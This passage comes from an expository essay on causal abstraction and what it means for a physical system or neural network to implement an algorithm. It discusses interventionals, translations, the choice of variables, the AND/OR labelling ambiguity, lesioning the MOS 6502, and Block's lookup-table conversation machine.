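Such a check involves far more cases for the larger network, whose inputs are three shapes. There are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base input with one source of replacement values, and 531,441 combinations with two sources. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies the match.

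They also prove that any alignment of this kind breaks down into three simpler operations. For the small network, we first drop the second layer and connect the first layer directly to the output, which reduces thirteen variables to nine. Then we merge H1 with H2 and H3 with H4, which leaves seven. Finally, we merge values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become 0.

### Values that never occur

The map for B1 can't apply to all values of H1 and H2. If we force H1 and H2 both to 1 while X3 and X4 match, the map gives B1 = 1 because H1 and H2 are equal, and the circuit then returns C = 1. But the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which translates to C = 0. The map can also fail when H1 and H2 are unequal. If H1 is 200, H2 is 0, and X3 and X4 differ, the network outputs 0.01, which translates to C = 0, but the circuit returns 1 when neither pair matches.

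No input of 0s and 1s produces (1, 1) or (200, 0) in the first layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore use partial maps, which leave some values untranslated. Beckers and Halpern had required a translation for every value. In *Causal Abstraction*, the intermediate maps cover only values that some input produces, so we can translate only interchange interventions.

This also makes the maps much less arbitrary. Once we have chosen the groups and how to translate the inputs, the rest follows, because a group's values on an input must translate to the high-level variable's value on the corresponding input. Some groupings allow no such map. For example, H1 alone can't be mapped to B1. H1 is 0 both when X1 and X2 are 1 and when X1 is 0 and X2 is 1, but B1 is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

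The resulting claim about the network is weaker, because the equality circuit describes how the network behaves with internal values it actually produces, but perhaps not with others.

### Separating mixed quantities

The small network's neurons divide into separate groups because Geiger and colleagues chose its weights by hand. Trained networks tend to spread each quantity over neurons that also carry others, so it may be impossible to divide their neurons this way.

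*Causal Abstraction* has a simple example, a model that outputs 1 if two inputs, P and Q, are both 1. Two neurons, N1 and N2, stand between the inputs and the output, and each has a mixture of P and Q as its value:

$$N_1 = 0.94P + 0.34Q, \qquad N_2 = -0.34P + 0.94Q$$

| P, Q | N1 | N2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 |

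These equations describe a rotation by 20 degrees, since 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of that angle. The output mechanism reverses the rotation, adds the two recovered quantities and checks whether the sum is 2.

We can't use N1 for P and N2 for Q, even though N1 has a different value on each of the four inputs and so we can always read P off it. Suppose we run the model on P = 0, Q = 1 but give N1 the value it has on P = 1, Q = 0. If N1 stood for P alone, both quantities would be 1 and so would the output. But changing N1 disturbs both quantities, and the recovered values add up to 1.77, so the output is 0.

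Rotating the two values back separates them:

$$P' = 0.94N_1 - 0.34N_2, \qquad Q' = 0.34N_1 + 0.94N_2$$

P′ now always equals P, and Q′ always equals Q. To set P′ to 1 during the run on P = 0, Q = 1, we must change N1 from 0.34 to 1.28 and N2 from 0.94 to 0.60. The output then becomes 1, as it should.

This change to the neurons isn't a hard intervention, because the new values depend on what the neurons would otherwise have done. If Q had been 0, setting P′ to 1 would have required 0.94 and −0.34 instead. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of operation an interventional. It replaces the old mechanisms with new ones that may depend on the old ones. A hard intervention is the special case in which the new mechanisms are constants.

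Interventionals can be almost any operation, including ones that don't resemble setting a variable. One example reverses whatever a binary variable's mechanism returns. Applying it twice restores the original mechanism, whereas setting a variable to 1 twice is the same as setting it to 1 once. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for sets of interventionals that combine the way hard interventions do. They call such a set an intervention algebra, and two laws characterize it. Interventionals on different variables give the same result in either order, and when two target the same variable, the later one cancels the earlier.

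Decimal digits show how this can reveal variables that weren't in the original model. Suppose a variable has the value 472. An interventional that changes the tens digit to 0 and leaves the other digits alone turns 472 into 402. We can change the tens and the units in either order with the same result, and a second change to the tens replaces the first. These operations behave exactly like hard interventions on a model with a separate variable for each digit. Likewise, the operations that set P′ and Q′ behave as if P′ and Q′ were ordinary variables.

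A translation makes them ordinary variables. It is a one-to-one map $\tau$ from the states of a model to states described in new variables, so it loses no information. To find out how the new variables change, we convert their values back into the old ones, apply the old mechanisms, and convert the results forward again:

$$\mathcal{F}^{*}(v^{*}) = \tau\big(\mathcal{F}(\tau^{-1}(v^{*}))\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ stands for all the old mechanisms together and $\mathcal{F}^{*}$ for all the new ones. For the two neurons, this gives a model in which P′ copies P, Q′ copies Q, and the output is 1 if P′ + Q′ = 2. Geiger and colleagues prove that every translation is an exact transformation. Hard interventions on the new variables always correspond to interventionals on the old ones, and these interventionals form an intervention algebra.

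### More general versions

Several researchers have restated causal abstraction in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) traces such definitions back to 2020. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) uses one definition for both probabilistic models and continuous variables. It also allows for concepts that don't correspond to separate groups of variables, such as three directions in the plane of two neurons' activations.

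They offer cases like the rotated neurons as counterexamples to Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive apart from minor technical exceptions. But a strong abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense would need a hard intervention on N1 or N2 that corresponds to setting P′ alone, and there isn't one. The counterexample seems to work only with a broader notion of intervention.

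Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, generalize further, from interventions to any set of queries about a model. Their definition includes exact transformations, constructive abstractions and abstractions that involve translation as special cases, and it also applies to quantum circuits. They also introduce a stricter kind of constructive abstraction, in which each high-level mechanism must match the part of the low-level model that carries it out. They argue that Englberger and Dhami's definition, once corrected, covers only this stricter kind.

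### No computation without abstraction

An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a system if we can translate the system's variables so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. The equality network needs no translation, while the model with two mixed neurons needs a rotation. Geiger and colleagues propose the principle "No Computation without Abstraction", under which a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system.

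The principle uses "only if" rather than "if and only if" partly because some philosophers hold that a computing system's states must also represent something, as when marks on a tape stand for a number, and the definition does not require this. Geiger and colleagues suggest that readers can, if they prefer, take the principle as an account of "syntactic" implementation, which leaves room for further conditions about meaning.

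The other reason is that the principle allows any one-to-one translation, however strange. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a second circuit that has the same four inputs as the equality circuit. In it, D1 compares A1 with A2, but nothing depends on D1. D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and C copies D2. This circuit is much like the earlier device that skips the intermediate steps, with an unused comparison added.

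To translate it, let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. This map is one-to-one, because we can recover D2 from B1 and B2. On input (1, 1, 0, 1), D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, as in the equality circuit. The translated model is the equality circuit, with the same mechanism for every variable.

Interventions therefore also match, but only because the low-level operations are complex. To set B1 to 0, we have to set D1 to 0 and replace D2's mechanism with one that ignores the first pair and returns 1 if A3 and A4 differ.

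| Change | D1 | D2 | C | Translated B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| set D1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| set B1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the second row, we just set D1. The output doesn't change, and in the translated variables we appear to have changed B1 and B2 together. The third row gives the result the equality algorithm requires, but we got it by adding a comparison of A3 with A4, which the original circuit didn't have as a separate step.

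Geiger and colleagues leave open at this point whether we would want to say that this circuit implements the equality algorithm. It is hard to see how adding an idle comparison could turn a device that skips the intermediate steps into one that performs them. But the definition can't exclude the case by appealing to the circuit's real variables, because under it B1 and B2 are as legitimate as D1 and D2. Excluding the case would require a limit on translations or an independent reason to describe the hardware in terms of D1 and D2.

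## Which variables should the model of the hardware contain?

The circuit with D1 and D2 becomes an equality circuit only after we redescribe it in terms of B1 and B2. If we had described the same hardware with B1 and B2 from the start, we would have found an equality circuit without redescribing anything. Under the causal account, what a piece of hardware counts as computing therefore depends partly on how we model it.

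### Three descriptions of a chip

A physicist could describe a chip designed to run the equality circuit by the positions of electric charges in the silicon. An electrical engineer would probably use node voltages, with one variable for each stretch of connected metal, because the voltage is nearly the same all along it. A logic designer would use logic levels, which distinguish only a low range of voltages from a high one.

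Each description can be a causal model, but the models allow different interventions. In the charge model, we can move a single electron, which has no noticeable effect on any voltage. In the voltage model, we can set a node to 0.85 volts. If the chip's low range is 0.2 to 0.7 volts and its high range is 1.0 to 1.5 volts, 0.85 volts corresponds to no logic level, so a map from the voltage model to the logic-level model has to leave that setting out.

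Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, accept that one system can have several physical descriptions, from the quantum scale up to the readings of a laboratory voltmeter. But they treat each description as a scientific hypothesis that must meet the usual standards of evidence. If we could choose the physical description freely, we would again face Putnam's argument that even a rock implements every finite automaton.

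A poor choice of variables can also make us miss an implementation. Suppose our model contains only the logic levels on the chip's four input pins and its output pin. It then has 2^5 = 32 possible states, while the equality circuit has 2^7 = 128. No map from 32 states can reach all 128, so the circuit isn't an abstraction of this model, even if the chip has internal nodes that carry B1 and B2.

### One gate, two functions

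Logic levels still need labels. Fresco and colleagues describe a gate whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If we label high voltage 1, the gate computes AND, which returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. If we label it 0, the same gate computes OR, which returns 1 if at least one input is 1. We can't determine which labelling is correct by intervening on the gate. Forcing an input high sets it to 1 under one labelling and to 0 under the other, and the output matches the prediction in both cases.

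The equality circuit has the same problem. If we swap the labels on every wire, each gate returns 1 when its inputs differ, and the whole circuit returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. A NOT gate, however, is still a NOT gate after the swap.

Fresco and colleagues use the same labels on every wire. Constructive abstraction is more permissive because it maps each variable separately. If we label the two inputs and the output of the AND/OR gate separately, it implements eight of the sixteen possible functions of two inputs, namely those with an odd number of 1s among their four outputs. Equality isn't one of them, because changing one input of an equality gate always changes its output, whereas changing one input of the AND/OR gate changes its output only when the other input is high. No choice of labels removes that difference. Causal structure can therefore distinguish this gate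 from an equality gate, but it can't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR.

Oron Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) presents a harder case for the view that AND and OR are two names for a single causal structure. It describes gates that use low (L), medium (M) and high (H) voltages. One of them outputs H if exactly one input is H, L if both inputs are L, and M otherwise. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so a table of its behavior needs only six rows. To treat the gate as an ordinary two-valued one, we have to group two of the levels together, which we can do in three ways.

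| Inputs | Output | M and H together as 1 | L and M together as 0 | L and H together as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| L, M | M | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| L, H | H | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| M, M | M | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M, H | H | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| H, H | M | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 0 | 0, 0 → 1 |

The gate computes OR if M is grouped with H as 1, and exclusive OR if M is grouped with L as 0. Exclusive OR returns 1 when the inputs differ, so it is an equality gate with its output labels swapped. No relabelling turns OR into exclusive OR. Grouping L with H doesn't work, because the inputs 0, 0 then sometimes give 0 and sometimes 1.

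Shagrir points out that this is much weaker than what Putnam and Searle claimed. Within each description, the same voltage always gets the same label, and the gate meets Chalmers's conditions. Some systems implement more than one computation, but it doesn't follow that every system implements every computation.

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, would avoid the problem by identifying the gate's computation with its table of voltages, which stays the same whatever labels we use. He admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two devices are computationally equivalent. Fresco and colleagues object that, on this view, an AND gate working between 0 and 10 volts and another working between 50 and 100 volts would compute different functions. On the causal account, the voltage table is the low-level model, and two devices with different tables can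 still share an abstraction.

The gate's surroundings might also settle the matter. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir imagines connecting a gate to sensors and a moving arm. He argues that we would explain the arm's movement by OR with some connections and by AND with others. Frances Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the gate's computational description is no longer indeterminate once we have specified what the gate does at each voltage. In *Implementation and Interpretation*, Williams (2023) separates the question of which structure a system implements from the question of what it computes, which this debate tends to conflate. This distinction works well for the AND/OR gate, which has one structure and two interpretations. But the three-level gate has two structures, and the simplest conclusion is that it implements both.

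### What makes a good variable

Even when several sets of variables fit the same hardware, some are better than others. The modeler should be able to set each variable without thereby setting another. For example, a node's voltage and its logic level can't both be variables in one model, because setting the voltage also sets the level.

This gives us a reason to prefer D1 and D2 if the chip has a node for each. A probe can set either node alone. To set B1 alone, we would have to add a comparison of A3 with A4 that the chip doesn't contain. But we can't require that every variable be settable with a single probe, because that would also exclude the quantities that the two mixed neurons carry, even though we can set those with simple arithmetic on both neurons.

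Setting a variable should also have one definite effect. Setting total cholesterol does not, and Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used it in 2004 as an example of an ambiguous manipulation. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) works through a version with made-up numbers, in which average heart disease equals 2 × LDL − HDL. If LDL and HDL vary independently and by the same amount, average heart disease in the undisturbed population is half a unit higher for each extra unit of total cholesterol. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease therefore predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise heart disease by 0.5.

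| How we raise the total by 1 | Change in heart disease |
|---|---|
| LDL up by 1 | +2 |
| HDL up by 1 | −1 |
| both up by 0.5 | +0.5 |

Only the last action gives the predicted result. Reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, doesn't solve the problem. Raising LDL by 0.5 raises heart disease by 1 and total cholesterol by 0.5, but the reversed model predicts that total cholesterol will rise by only 1/6.

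"Set this node low" is ambiguous in the same sense, since it could mean 0.3 volts or 0.6. This is harmless on a working chip because the next gate responds the same way to both. The ambiguity does matter for the failed grouping of the three-level gate, as it does for total cholesterol, because "set both inputs to 0" could mean two low voltages or two high ones, which give different results.

Finally, the relations between variables should be stable, meaning that they still hold when other conditions change. Woodward has defended criteria of this kind for choosing variables. A gate's exact output voltage may drift as the chip warms up, while its logic level stays the same. The figure of 0.5 for cholesterol is much less stable, since it would be 2 in a population where only LDL varied.

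These criteria don't determine a single best model. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a model whose only variable is always 0 makes no false predictions, so we also need variables from which we can learn something we want to know.

### Which actions count as interventions

Even with good variables, we have to decide which physical actions count as setting them. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a conversation. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too, and asks him to try again. When he finally gets the result she predicted, she concludes that she was right.

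Sofia's rule sounds reasonable. An action counts as an intervention on B if it gives B the intended behaviour, leaves every other variable's mechanism alone and creates no new dependencies. But Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this is the same as counting an action as an intervention exactly when the model predicts its result:

$$a \text{ counts as } i \iff P_a = P_{\mathcal{M}_i}$$

Here $P_a$ is the distribution of the variables after action $a$, and $P_{\mathcal{M}_i}$ is the distribution that the model $\mathcal{M}$ predicts after intervention $i$. Under this rule, no experiment can count against a model that fits the undisturbed system. A model in which B causes A would pass, just as Sofia's does.

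They also show that the circularity is hard to avoid, because it follows from four requirements that each look sensible:

- An action that has the same result as an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
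- An action that creates new dependencies between variables doesn't count as an intervention.

We have to give up at least one of these. We could accept only interventions that cut a variable off completely from its causes. We could instead count any suitable action that gives B the intended value as an intervention on B, even if it also changes A, in which case Omar's first success at making B equal 5 would have refuted Sofia. Or we could count only the simplest action that gives B the intended value, just as we should ignore participants who also took up hard exercise to compensate if we want to know what smoking does to the heart.

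But simplicity depends on how we measure it. In another of their examples, someone can stand in any of six places. Of the three on the left, the nearest brings a penalty and the other two bring a reward. "Go left" brings a reward two times in three if it means choosing one of those three at random, but always brings the penalty if it means taking the fewest steps.

The same problem affects claims about implementation. Suppose an engineer says that a certain node on a chip carries B1, but when we force the node to the other level, the output doesn't change. The engineer could answer that our probe must have disturbed B2 as well. Unless we agreed beforehand on what counts as setting B1, the engineer can always give that answer, and the claim is untestable.

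Causal abstraction doesn't provide a rule for choosing the hardware model's variables. To use an exact transformation, we must already know which actions are low-level interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that using a still lower-level model to identify them leads to an infinite regress. They regard artificial neural networks as an exception, because it is clear what it means to set a neuron's activation.

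### Removing transistors one at a time

The low-level interventions are also clear in a simulated chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used methods that neuroscientists use on brains to study a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. They used the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours".

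Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn from a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were needed for some games but not others, and some of these were needed for only one game. A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might mistakenly conclude that a part needed for only one behavior is specialized for that behavior.

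Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to simple components, such as adders, that all sorts of programs use. The interventions were exact and their effects were real, but whether a game starts is a coarse measure that doesn't correspond to any step in the processor's work. Removing a transistor also tests only whether the chip works without it, not what information the transistor carries when it is working.

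Observation without intervention was no more successful. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of those examined had a direct role in setting it.

The authors suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also think the right structure would be fairly easy to test if we had a way to come up with it. For example, we could group transistors into gates and gates into an adder, force the gates to particular values, and compare the resulting sums with those the adder should give. Causal abstraction gives a precise test of this kind, but someone has to propose the adder first.

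### From device to network to algorithm

When researchers study a neural network, their low-level model usually contains the activations of its units. This makes interventions easy to define, but an activation is already an abstract quantity. A computer stores this number in memory cells as a pattern of bits, and each bit value corresponds to a range of voltage or charge. The same unit's activation may occupy different cells on different runs, and the same network can run on different kinds of chips.

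Showing that a physical machine implements an algorithm therefore requires showing that the network is an abstraction of the device and that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. Engineers largely ensure the first by designing chips to do the arithmetic correctly. Nobody has done this for a brain, so a model of a brain's neurons needs separate evidence that it is an abstraction of the brain.

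Even on a computer, the fit between device and network isn't perfect. The small equality network uses the weight 0.99, which ordinary binary arithmetic can't represent exactly, so the machine uses a very close approximation. The difference doesn't matter in this network because we only check whether the output is above 0. To account for it, we could include the rounding in the network model or allow small errors in the map.

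We can combine the two steps because exact transformations can be chained. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the model of the machine, $\mathcal{N}$ the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. If $(\tau_1, \omega_1)$ takes the machine to the network and $(\tau_2, \omega_2)$ takes the network to the algorithm, then

$$\tau_2\big(\tau_1(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{M}_i))\big) = \tau_2\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{N}_{\omega_1(i)})\big) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega_2(\omega_1(i))})$$

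The first equality holds because the network is an exact transformation of the machine, and the second because the algorithm is an exact transformation of the network. An intervention that sets B1 in the algorithm must correspond to some intervention on the network, which must in turn correspond to some operation on the machine.

Constructive abstractions are especially simple to combine. In the small network, B1 corresponds to the units H1 and H2. If the machine stores each unit as a 32-bit number, B1 corresponds to 64 bits, none of which belongs to B2.

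With translation, the quantities P′ and Q′ each depend on both of the mixed neurons, and so on both the bits that store N1 and the bits that store N2. The bits therefore no longer divide into one group for P′ and another for Q′. The chain can still be an exact transformation, but only if the step from device to network covers operations that read both neurons, compute new values and write them back, as well as operations that overwrite a neuron with a fixed number.

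The chain breaks if the device matches the network only in its inputs and outputs. Software that prepares a network for a particular chip often merges several operations into one to save time, so some intermediate values may never appear separately in the hardware. Suppose it merged the layers of the small equality network so that no part of the hardware carried H1 or H2. An experimenter could still set those units in an ordinary copy of the network and find B1 there, but that would not show that the chip has a counterpart to B1.

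## Is producing the same outputs enough?

Two systems are input-output equivalent if they give the same output on every input. A chip that is equivalent to the equality network only in this sense still gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs. Equivalence under intervention also requires that we can set the algorithm's intermediate variables in the system and get the same results as setting them in the algorithm. In the equality circuit, B1 and B2 can each be left alone or set to either of two values, which gives 144 cases across the sixteen inputs. Input-output equivalence covers only the 16 cases in which both are left alone, not the other 128.

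### Behavior as a model with two variables

Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that any input-output behavior is itself a causal model, with the inputs connected directly to the outputs. For the equality task, let X have sixteen possible values, one for each combination of inputs, and let Y be the correct answer for X. To compare a device with this model, we match X with the device's four inputs and Y with its output, and put everything else in the leftover group.

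The simplest causal model of an algorithm has two variables, an input X and an output Y. Setting X supplies an input, so the device and the model agree if the device gives the right answer. Setting Y overrides the output, so they agree however the device works. The two-variable model is therefore a constructive abstraction of every device with the right behavior, and of no others. Input-output equivalence is the weakest case of equivalence under intervention, in which the algorithm has no intermediate variables.

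Some methods for explaining neural networks test only this weakest case. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains a network's output on an input x by finding a simpler model that behaves similarly on nearby inputs. It scores the simple model $\mathcal{H}$ against the network $\mathcal{L}$ by their average disagreement over a set $\Delta_x$ of those inputs:

$$\frac{1}{|\Delta_x|}\sum_{x' \in \Delta_x} \mathrm{Distance}\big(\mathrm{Out}(\mathcal{L}_{x'}),\, \mathrm{Out}(\mathcal{H}_{x'})\big)$$

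The simple model may be a decision tree with many internal steps, but the score doesn't measure them. If we used the equality circuit to explain the earlier device that checks whether the sum of the inputs is even, the average disagreement would be 0, even though that device has nothing like B1.

### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a more dramatic example. Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone types. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every one in which the machine's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.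 If the person replies with C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour.

The machine replies as sensibly as a person would, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

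Block's machine is a harder case for a theory of implementation than Putnam's rock or the lamp panel, which fail because they wouldn't respond correctly to other inputs. It stores a reply even to remarks that nobody will ever make, so it satisfies every counterfactual about its inputs and outputs. Only counterfactuals about its internal states can distinguish it from a system that works out its replies.

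An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block takes an old estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Hector Levesque argues that even a much simpler kind of conversation is too complex to produce without the right mental qualities. Block answers the objection by saying that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that anyone who requires an intelligent system to avoid this explosion of possibilities has already put a condition on its internal process.

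Other philosophers reject Block's conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and argues that systems with the same input-output properties have the same mental properties. In his version of the example, a computer full of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain. Each row lists a pattern of signals from the senses, a pattern to send to the muscles, and the number of the spreadsheet to open next.

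Even if Pelczar is right about minds, the spreadsheets may not run the same algorithm as the brain they replace. The computer's only memory is the number of the open spreadsheet. If a visitor mentions her name and her home town, that one number reflects both facts, and no part of the system corresponds to the name alone. To change the name but keep the town, we would have to work out which spreadsheet would have been open if she had given a different name.

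### A table for the equality task

According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), a lookup table can produce the same outputs as a more elaborate process for any finite function, but it retrieves them instead of generating them. The equality task needs a table of sixteen rows, one for each input.

The simplest causal model of this table has the four inputs and an output C whose mechanism is the whole table. It has no internal variables, so nothing in it could correspond to B1. But a physical table needs a way to find the right row, so we can give it sixteen internal lines, one for each row. A line is on (1) if the input matches its row and off (0) otherwise, and C is 1 if any line that is on belongs to a row with the answer 1. On input 1, 1, 0, 1, only line 1101 is on, and C is 0.

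This model has more than enough internal states for the equality circuit, and we can determine B1 from the lines. Eight lines belong to inputs whose first pair matches, and eight to inputs whose first pair differs. We can try the second eight as the group for B1, with B1 = 0 if one of them is on and B1 = 1 if none is.

An interchange intervention shows the problem. We run the table on 1, 1, 0, 1 but set those eight lines to the values they have on 0, 1, 1, 1. Now two lines are on, 1101 and 0111. Both rows have the answer 0, so C stays 0. In the equality circuit, the corresponding intervention would make B1 and B2 both 0, so C would be 1.

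No other choice of lines works either. If an input's line is outside the group for B1, every line in the group is off. "All off" can stand for only one value of B1, so the group must contain all eight lines for the other value. Likewise, the group for B2 must contain all eight lines for one value of B2. Any two such groups share four lines, but constructive abstraction requires groups that don't overlap. So the table has no part that plays B1's role, even though it contains the information about B1.

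### How redescription lets the table pass

The earlier circuit with D1 and D2, which Geiger and colleagues call M*, is much like such a table, since D2 computes the whole answer and the comparison in D1 doesn't affect it. The circuit fails the test if we treat setting D1 as setting B1, but passes if we redescribe it so that D1 corresponds to B1 and whether D1 equals D2 corresponds to B2.

| D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 |
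|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This works because the final answer and the result for one pair together determine the result for the other pair. D2 has only two values, too few to represent the four combinations of B1 and B2, so the idle D1 carries the remaining information. To set B2 to 1, we make D2 compare A1 with A2 instead of computing the whole answer. On input (1, 1, 0, 1), this makes D2 and C both 1, as the equality circuit requires.

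The table with sixteen lines doesn't even need an idle comparison. Each line's four-digit label gives the values of A1 to A4. The values of A1, A3, B1 and B2 also identify the line, since A1 and B1 together determine A2, and A3 and B2 together determine A4. For example, line 1101 has A1 = 1, A3 = 0, B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. Setting B1 to 0 and keeping the other three values fixed means turning off line 1101 and turning on line 1001.

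| Change on input 1, 1, 0, 1 | Line that is on | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1101 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| set B1 to 0 | 1001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| set B2 to 1 | 1100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set B1 to 0 and B2 to 1 | 1000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The equality circuit gives the same values in every row. No input produces the remaining patterns of lines, in which none or several are on, so we can complete the translation by pairing them with the leftover values in any one-to-one way. The equality algorithm is therefore an abstraction-under-translation of a plain lookup table. But the table never compares A1 with A2, because we do that ourselves when we work out which line to turn on.

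Causal abstraction thus excludes lookup tables only if it limits which redescriptions are allowed. Sutter and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for almost any neural network and algorithm. Geiger and colleagues' revised paper defines implementation relative to "a suitable class" of translations, which could contain every one-to-one map or only linear ones.

We would exclude M* with a linear limit that leaves the inputs and output unchanged and allows only weighted sums of D1 and D2 as new internal variables. C copies D2, so C is a weighted sum of the new variables, and a given change to one of them always changes C by the same amount. But in the equality circuit, changing B1 from 1 to 0 raises C if B2 is 0 and lowers it if B2 is 1. The same argument excludes the sixteen-line table if its output adds up the lines whose rows have the answer 1.

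Allowing only linear maps might exclude too much, though. A device could perform both comparisons and store the two results as a single voltage with four levels, which a later gate decodes correctly. No linear map can split that voltage into two variables, but it seems wrong to conclude from this alone that the device doesn't carry out the equality algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count M* as an implementation even without a limit. They acknowledge the strong intuition that it isn't one, but they think the intuition is about good explanation rather than implementation. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we cared only about one device with a fixed set of inputs. Usually, though, we also want to predict what a system will do in new situations, and then it matters how the system carries out the algorithm.

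Lookup tables are especially bad at new situations. *Representation in large language models* notes that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, and uses this to argue that language models are not just tables. One of its examples is a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible game tree. On ordinary games, 99.98% of the network's moves were still legal. This is good evidence that the network doesn't just use a table of memorized games, but it doesn't identify the algorithm the network uses instead.

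### Tables inside larger systems

A system can implement an algorithm even if it contains a lookup table. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper remembers that 7 × 6 is 42 instead of working it out, but is still doing long multiplication. Likewise, if we replace the gate for B1 in the equality circuit with a table of four rows, the circuit still compares each pair and then compares the results. Every intervention on B1, B2 and C has the same effect as before.

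Chalmers holds that a system keeps its causal organization if we replace a sufficiently small part with another that performs the same local function, as when a silicon chip replaces a neuron. He also cites Block's giant lookup tables as a reason not to rest the case for machine minds on behavior alone. These claims are consistent only if a table that replaces the whole system is too big to count as a small part.

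The causal account gives a more exact test of whether a table is too large. A table can replace part of the system if the algorithm has no variables for what happens inside that part. The four-row table passes because the equality algorithm includes B1 but no variables for the steps in computing it. Suppose a more detailed algorithm first checks whether A1 is 1 and A2 is 0, then whether A1 is 0 and A2 is 1, and sets B1 to 1 if neither is true. The four-row table could not be used to implement this algorithm, because nothing in the table corresponds to the two checks. The sixteen-row table, however, does implement the two-variable model.

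Each mechanism in a finite causal model could be a table. The equality circuit would then be three tables of four rows each, only four rows fewer than the single table of sixteen. The saving grows quickly as the number of possible shapes increases. If each input can be any of ten shapes, the single table needs 10,000 rows, while the circuit needs 204, with 100 for each pair and four for the final comparison. An eleventh shape adds 4,641 rows to the single table but only 42 to the circuit.

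Block suggests a hybrid conversation machine that would be easier to build, with relatively few stored conversations and some simple tricks for everything else. Whether it implements a given algorithm for conversation depends on which intermediate steps the algorithm includes and whether the machine has a separate part for each of them. Even the original machine implements an algorithm, which is to search a list for conversations that begin in a certain way. If we changed the stored list halfway through a conversation, the machine's next reply would change as expected from that algorithm.

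## How are computations that unfold over time modelled?

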